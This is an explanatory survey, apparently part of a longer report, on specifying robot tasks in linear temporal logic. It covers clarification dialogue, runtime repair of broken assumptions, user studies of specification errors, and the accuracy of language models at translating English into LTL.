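1. It adds what the robot's sensors currently detect, such as a blue cube on the table, and tries synthesis again.
2. If that fails, it computes a counterstrategy. Here the environment can win by keeping the blue cube out of sight.
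3. It derives an assumption that would rule this out, □◇observed_cube_blue, and turns it into a question: "Will the blue block remain within reach?"
4. If the user says yes, it adds the assumption and tries again. It continues until synthesis succeeds or the user has rejected every suggestion.

The question's phrase "remain within reach" suggests that the block will always be there, but the formula requires only that the robot see it again and again. A user who planned to move the block for a moment might truthfully say no and so reject a true assumption. For stacking, the robot may also ask whether the user will remove a block that is in the way. If the user says yes and then forgets, the assumption is false and the robot may never finish.

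To collect instructions, the researchers showed online workers videos of a simulated Baxter and asked what they would tell the robot to make it behave that way. They selected 60 of the replies, 39 for sorting and 21 for stacking. A model trained on all 60 fully recovered the meaning of 42 of them, but because it had already seen these instructions, this is weak evidence of how well it would handle new ones. Separate models for each task recovered 28 of the 39 sorting instructions and 19 of the 21 stacking instructions.

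These figures measure only the translation. Boteanu and colleagues demonstrated the spoken questions on a real Baxter robot but did not measure whether users answered them correctly. The system asks questions only when a specification is unrealizable, so if it mistranslates an instruction into a realizable specification, the robot carries out the wrong task without asking anything.

A later Rochester project, which did not involve Kress-Gazit, used questions to find facts missing from the map. Rosser, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots*, simulated a robot flying between modules of the International Space Station. When synthesis fails, the software adds a possible connection between two modules to a copy of the map and tries again. If that makes the task possible, it asks the user whether the connection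 exists. This question is easier to answer reliably than the Baxter's because it concerns the station's current layout rather than future events.

### Repairing a task while the robot is running

Since 2024, Kress-Gazit's group has also worked on assumptions that turn out to be false during a run. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to get from an assembly area to a loading area without sharing a region with an obstacle. The robot plans to go through an aisle, assuming that the obstacle will stay in a nearby walkway, but the obstacle then moves into the aisle.

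Meng and Kress-Gazit's software weakens the broken assumption to allow what the robot has just observed. If the task is now unrealizable, the software searches for a new skill that makes it possible again, in this case driving through the walkway. The robot's task stays the same, and the user doesn't have to add an assumption about the obstacle. An earlier method would have required the user to assume that the obstacle repeatedly leaves the aisle, and the robot would have waited for it to leave. The researchers demonstrated their software on a Stretch, a mobile robot with an arm, in a factory-like setting. The software monitors only safety assumptions.

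The search for new skills becomes too slow as the number of propositions grows. In *INPROVF*, a language model proposes the skills and the synthesis tool Slugs checks them. In one test, a robot is carrying a full cup when the cup unexpectedly becomes empty, and the robot must not take an empty cup into the next area. The model first receives English descriptions of the workspace, the controller and the broken assumption. If its proposal fails the check, the software computes a counterstrategy and looks for dead ends and loops, the same two kinds of failure that LTLMoP explains to users. It then gives the model an English description of the safety requirement that the new skill violates or the goal that the robot still cannot reach.

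The researchers tested 12 violations three times each, using OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview and allowing up to five rounds of feedback. The system repaired the violation in 35 of the 36 runs, or 97%. The success rate fell to 72% without the feedback and to 56% without the English descriptions. In the smallest workspace, the older search took 144 seconds on average, compared with 92 seconds for the new system. The older search failed to finish within 50 minutes in any of the three larger workspaces.

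Slugs checks a proposed skill only as a list of states before, during and after the action, so a skill can pass even if the physical robot cannot perform it.

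## What do studies of users show about how hard correct specification is?

Kress-Gazit and her co-authors on the SLURP paper held that the person who wants a robot to do a task should be the one to specify it, with little or no training. That person should be able to state the task in ordinary language and be told, also in ordinary language, what the robot will do and what is wrong with the request. People who know LTL would extend the system with new kinds of action. Lignos and colleagues also wanted the software to report errors before the robot moves.

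They didn't think structured English met this standard. They wrote that with it, "users still need to understand many details of the logical representation", and of synthesis. The paper argues for replacing structured English and gives no measurements to support this claim, but the claim is consistent with the trouble with "go to" and "were".

### Fourteen people and a bomb-disposal robot

Lignos and colleagues tested SLURP on inexperienced users. Fourteen people played a first-person video game in which they had to clear a floor of fourteen rooms with the help of a simulated robot, Junior. The player rescued hostages and stopped the hostage takers from escaping, while Junior searched rooms and defused bombs on command. Players lost the game if they entered a room with a live bomb. The researchers told the players to talk to Junior as they would to a person who needed instructions, and did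 not suggest any wording. After four training scenarios, all fourteen players completed the final one.

The players gave 628 commands. The researchers excluded 69 of them: typing errors, jokes (one was an order to dance), remarks like "good job", orders that Junior couldn't carry out in the game, needless repeats of commands that SLURP had already failed to understand, and commands lost to faults in the simulation. SLURP understood 526 of the remaining 559, or 94.1%, and each of these led to a working controller. The other 33 failed for these reasons:

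| Cause | Commands | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong part of speech | 10 | "Rescue" tagged as a noun in "Rescue the hostages" |
| Verb not linked to an action | 9 | "walk" |
| Shorthand | 7 | "defuse" on its own |
| Role in the sentence not recognised | 2 | "around" in "Turn around" |
| Parsing error | 1 | missing subject not restored in "Go to north rooms, then go to east rooms" |
| Other | 4 | "it" in "If you see a bomb, defuse it" |

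The tagger had been trained mainly on news text, which contains very few commands. SLURP's replies helped the players recover. A player who read "Sorry, but I don't know how to walk" could try "go" instead.

The 94.1% may overstate how well SLURP understood commands. The researchers labelled each command automatically from SLURP's own response, so a command that SLURP misread without noticing would count as understood. There can't have been too many of these, since every player finished the game, but a player who sees the robot go to the wrong room can simply give another order. The figure also leaves out 69 commands, and 526 is only 84% of all 628. Some of the 69 were never real commands, but others were typing errors or repeats of failed commands, which are part of using such a system.

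The bigger limitation is that players gave short orders, such as "Defuse the bomb and go to the lab", and watched the result. They didn't have to write environment assumptions or make a dozen requirements work together in situations they hadn't seen yet. The study is good evidence that untrained people can give SLURP simple orders, but almost no evidence about whether they can write a reactive specification.

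### Putting one sentence into logic

Research on how people handle LTL itself began at Brown University, after two researchers heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk on robot planning. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. When Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues published *Little Tricky Logic* in 2022, they knew of virtually no earlier work on human factors in this area.

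The study had four rounds of tests. In the first, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote questions and answered each other's, which supplied material for the later rounds. Participants then translated short English sentences into LTL, translated formulas into English, and judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. Most questions concerned a panel with three coloured lights.

| Group | Wrong, English to LTL | Wrong, LTL to English |
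| --- | --- | --- |
| 57 students (2021) | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers with some experience of LTL (2021) | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud (2022) | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, even though each question was a single sentence. (The researchers' 28% is a rough figure, because each of them wrote only two formulas.) One question asked for a formula that makes the red light come on at exactly one step. A typical wrong answer was

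◇(red ∧ ○□¬red)

This formula requires the light to be on at some step and to stay off after that, but it allows the light to flash any number of times before then. People who wrote it seem to have assumed that ◇ refers to the first red step. Two formal methods researchers and fifteen students made this kind of mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

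The most common error was to leave out □, so that a rule meant for every step applied only to the first. LTLMoP's users avoid this error because the grammar adds the □ to their rules, but they can still make some of the others. Several people put a condition one step too early or too late, much as an LTLMoP user does by writing "were" instead of "are". Others assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula changes it. An LTLMoP user who assumes this about *beep* will get a robot that may beep whenever no rule forbids it.

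*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports over 3,000 more responses, many of them about LTLf, a version of LTL for runs that end. When people at a research symposium on LTLf took the test, 34% of the formulas they wrote were wrong, though they were short of time and may have rushed the harder questions. Undergraduates in an embedded systems course got 66% wrong after only reading about LTL in a textbook, and 63% wrong on a harder set given out with the lecture on LTL.

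People can do better with training. Final-year and master's students in a course on LTLf synthesis answered 92% of the ordinary LTL questions correctly after one lecture on LTL, although that figure includes the easier reading questions. LTLMoP is meant for people who won't take such a course, so the undergraduates are probably the better comparison.

### When English is the problem

Some of these mistakes may have little to do with logic. In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* (2025), Gordon reexamined the wrong formulas from the last two rounds of the Brown study and linked 12 of the 25 student mistakes and 12 of the 15 expert mistakes to well-known features of ordinary English.

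One of these features is that the same sentence can describe a habit or a single occasion. "The door will open when you approach" could be about every approach or just the next one. Someone who reads a rule as describing a single occasion will leave out the □. Another is that "and" often means "and then" in English, while ∧ does not specify order. Several of the experts' mistakes were of this kind. Gordon did all the labelling alone and acknowledged that some of the 24 mistakes could be random slips that happen to fit a linguistic explanation.

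This carries over to LTLMoP more directly than the error rates do, because structured English looks like English and people are likely to read it the same way. "Go to the office" is the door problem in reverse, since the user means the robot should go once but the grammar makes it go repeatedly. SLURP's translation of "go to" fixes this, but it doesn't make the robot carry out two consecutive commands in order, as people tend to expect.

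### A semester of writing specifications

The closest match to an LTLMoP user's work comes from a class at Tel Aviv University. Ma'ayan and Maoz, in *Using Reactive Synthesis* (2023), followed 20 students who worked in pairs with Spectra, a specification language and toolset whose synthesizer, like LTLMoP's, handles GR(1). The students spent four weeks learning the language and nine weeks using it. The teachers explained what Spectra's statements mean but deliberately left out LTL and how synthesis works, so the students had to treat the synthesizer as a black box.

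The tasks ranged from a robot that avoids obstacles to traffic lights at a junction with pedestrians, bad weather and emergency vehicles. The class produced 88 specifications in 599 saved versions and exchanged 2,809 chat messages with the teachers. The median junction specification was about 200 lines long, with 17 assumptions and 30 requirements.

Of the specifications they saved, 12% were unrealizable, but all the participants reported bugs in realizable ones too. One team described its work as "realizable & well separated, but still not behaving as expected". A specification is well separated if the controller can't force the environment to break an assumption. The forklift forced such a break when it stopped forever.

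Another team ran into that problem. It had assumed that an engine fault would clear when the robot returned to its starting point. But the environment moves first in each round, so it has to set the fault before the robot moves. The robot could therefore break the assumption by returning to its starting point. The team fixed this by letting the fault clear one step later.

Four teams had trouble distinguishing the robot's side of the specification from the environment's. One team wrote requirements as assumptions, which left the robot free to ignore them. Synthesis still succeeded and the specification was well separated, so neither check revealed the mistake.

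Students found most of these bugs by watching the controller run in simulation. This is a weak test for rare events, and one team reported problems that appeared only once in many runs. The tools for explaining failures also performed poorly on specifications of this size. One unsynthesizable core contained 14 statements and took at least half an hour to compute, and one counterstrategy had more than 200 states. LTLMoP's explanations looked clear on a four-sentence hospital task, but there is no reason to expect them to be as clear for a 200-line specification.

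The students were experienced programmers, and Spectra offers far more language features than structured English, so the comparison with LTLMoP's users isn't exact. The study also had no second group solving the same tasks in an ordinary programming language. Some students thought synthesis suited the junction well, because the lights depend so heavily on the traffic, but that ordinary code would have been easier for the other tasks.

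### Can people spot a bad specification by reading it?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 adults on 30 cases each from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case gave a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's plans, shown as a formula, a decision tree, or indented English text. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win and, if not, whether this was because no plan could meet it or because some permitted plan would lose.

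On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%. They preferred the English text, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate than the formulas did.

They were also too ready to approve. They usually recognised a valid specification, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped there. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. (Familiarity did go with better scores, but the correlation was weak.)

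After a successful synthesis, an LTLMoP user must also judge whether everything the specification permits is acceptable. The user has the advantage over Siu's participants of having written the sentences and knowing what they were for, but this could also make it harder to see what the sentences leave out. LTLMoP specifications are not especially easy to read, either. Siu and colleagues' example of a complex formula is part of the herding task from Kress-Gazit's 2009 paper.

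### Handing the translation to a language model

Language models now do much of the work that SLURP's parser and templates did. *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* (Pan, Chou and Berenson, 2023) describes an early translator for robot commands that reached 75% accuracy with at most 12 human-written examples and 95% on average with large training sets. The command sets were narrow and mostly covered which rooms or landmarks to visit and avoid.

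Results since then vary enormously with the task:

- On general robot tasks, *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) put the ceiling at 88% for a translator called Lang2LTL without retraining.
- On 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, GPT-4o got only 49 right in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025). In one case it required an output to be set immediately on entering a mode, which the requirement did not.
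- In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), six models averaged about 75% on the first try over 15 requirements. The rate for a single requirement ran from 17% to 100%.

The difficulty of a translation seems to depend more on the formula than on the English sentence. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) used a benchmark of 1,475 formulas for control tasks. Models did worse as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English text had a less consistent effect.

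Automatic checks catch few translation errors. The translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced valid syntax 93.7% of the time but the right meaning only 27.8% of the time. 86.2% of its outputs were valid, satisfiable and non-trivial, so at least 58% passed all three checks but had the wrong meaning. The general-purpose models in the comparison got the meaning right at most 15.4% of the time, but they date from 2024 and are a poor guide to current models. A survey from August 2026, *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reported that no study had reduced the rate of wrong meanings below 10% in open-ended domains.

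Newer models will presumably lower that rate, but they can't remove ambiguity from the instruction. "Visit street 5" could mean one visit or repeated visits, and even a perfect translator couldn't tell from the words alone which the user wants. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) translates it as ◇street_5, a single visit, whereas LTLMoP's grammar would give □◇street_5, repeated visits.

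Their system is small enough to run on a robot, and its simplest version is closer to structured English than to a chatbot. A classifier answers fixed questions about the instruction, such as whether it names a place to avoid and which place. Each pattern it finds has one fixed formula, so the output is always valid LTL. On three benchmarks, the system matched or beat the best of 25 language models that can run locally. On one benchmark, the most accurate fine-tuned model made 3.6 times as many errors as the system did. By design, the system never asks the user for clarification, so when an instruction has two readings, it picks one without telling the user.

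Someone still has to check the result, and Gordon expects reviewing generated LTL to be more error-prone than reviewing generated code. A tool called PICK has people judge example runs instead of formulas. According to *Eventually, Understanding*, a March 2026 talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, PICK collects several candidate formulas and finds a run that satisfies one but not another, and the user says whether that run is acceptable. This repeats until at most one candidate is left. For the "exactly one red step" question, PICK could show a light that goes on, off, on and then off for good. A user who rejects this run rules out the flawed ◇ formula without reading it.

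Participants in the user study knew essentially no LTL and typically needed 8 to 13 such judgements per problem. Prasad, Austen and colleagues report that PICK worked significantly better than showing people the candidate formulas, and that it helps when none of the candidates is right. A related method, in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), found every target formula in its benchmarks with few questions, but has not yet been tried on people.

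This approach would need care with LTLMoP, because its specifications have the form φe ⇒ φs, which any run that breaks an assumption satisfies. If Mika hides in region 3 and the robot drives around beeping at nothing, the run breaks an assumption, but most users would call it unacceptable and so reject a correct specification. The software would have to ask about the assumptions separately, and the Tel Aviv students found those hard to tell from requirements even after weeks of practice.
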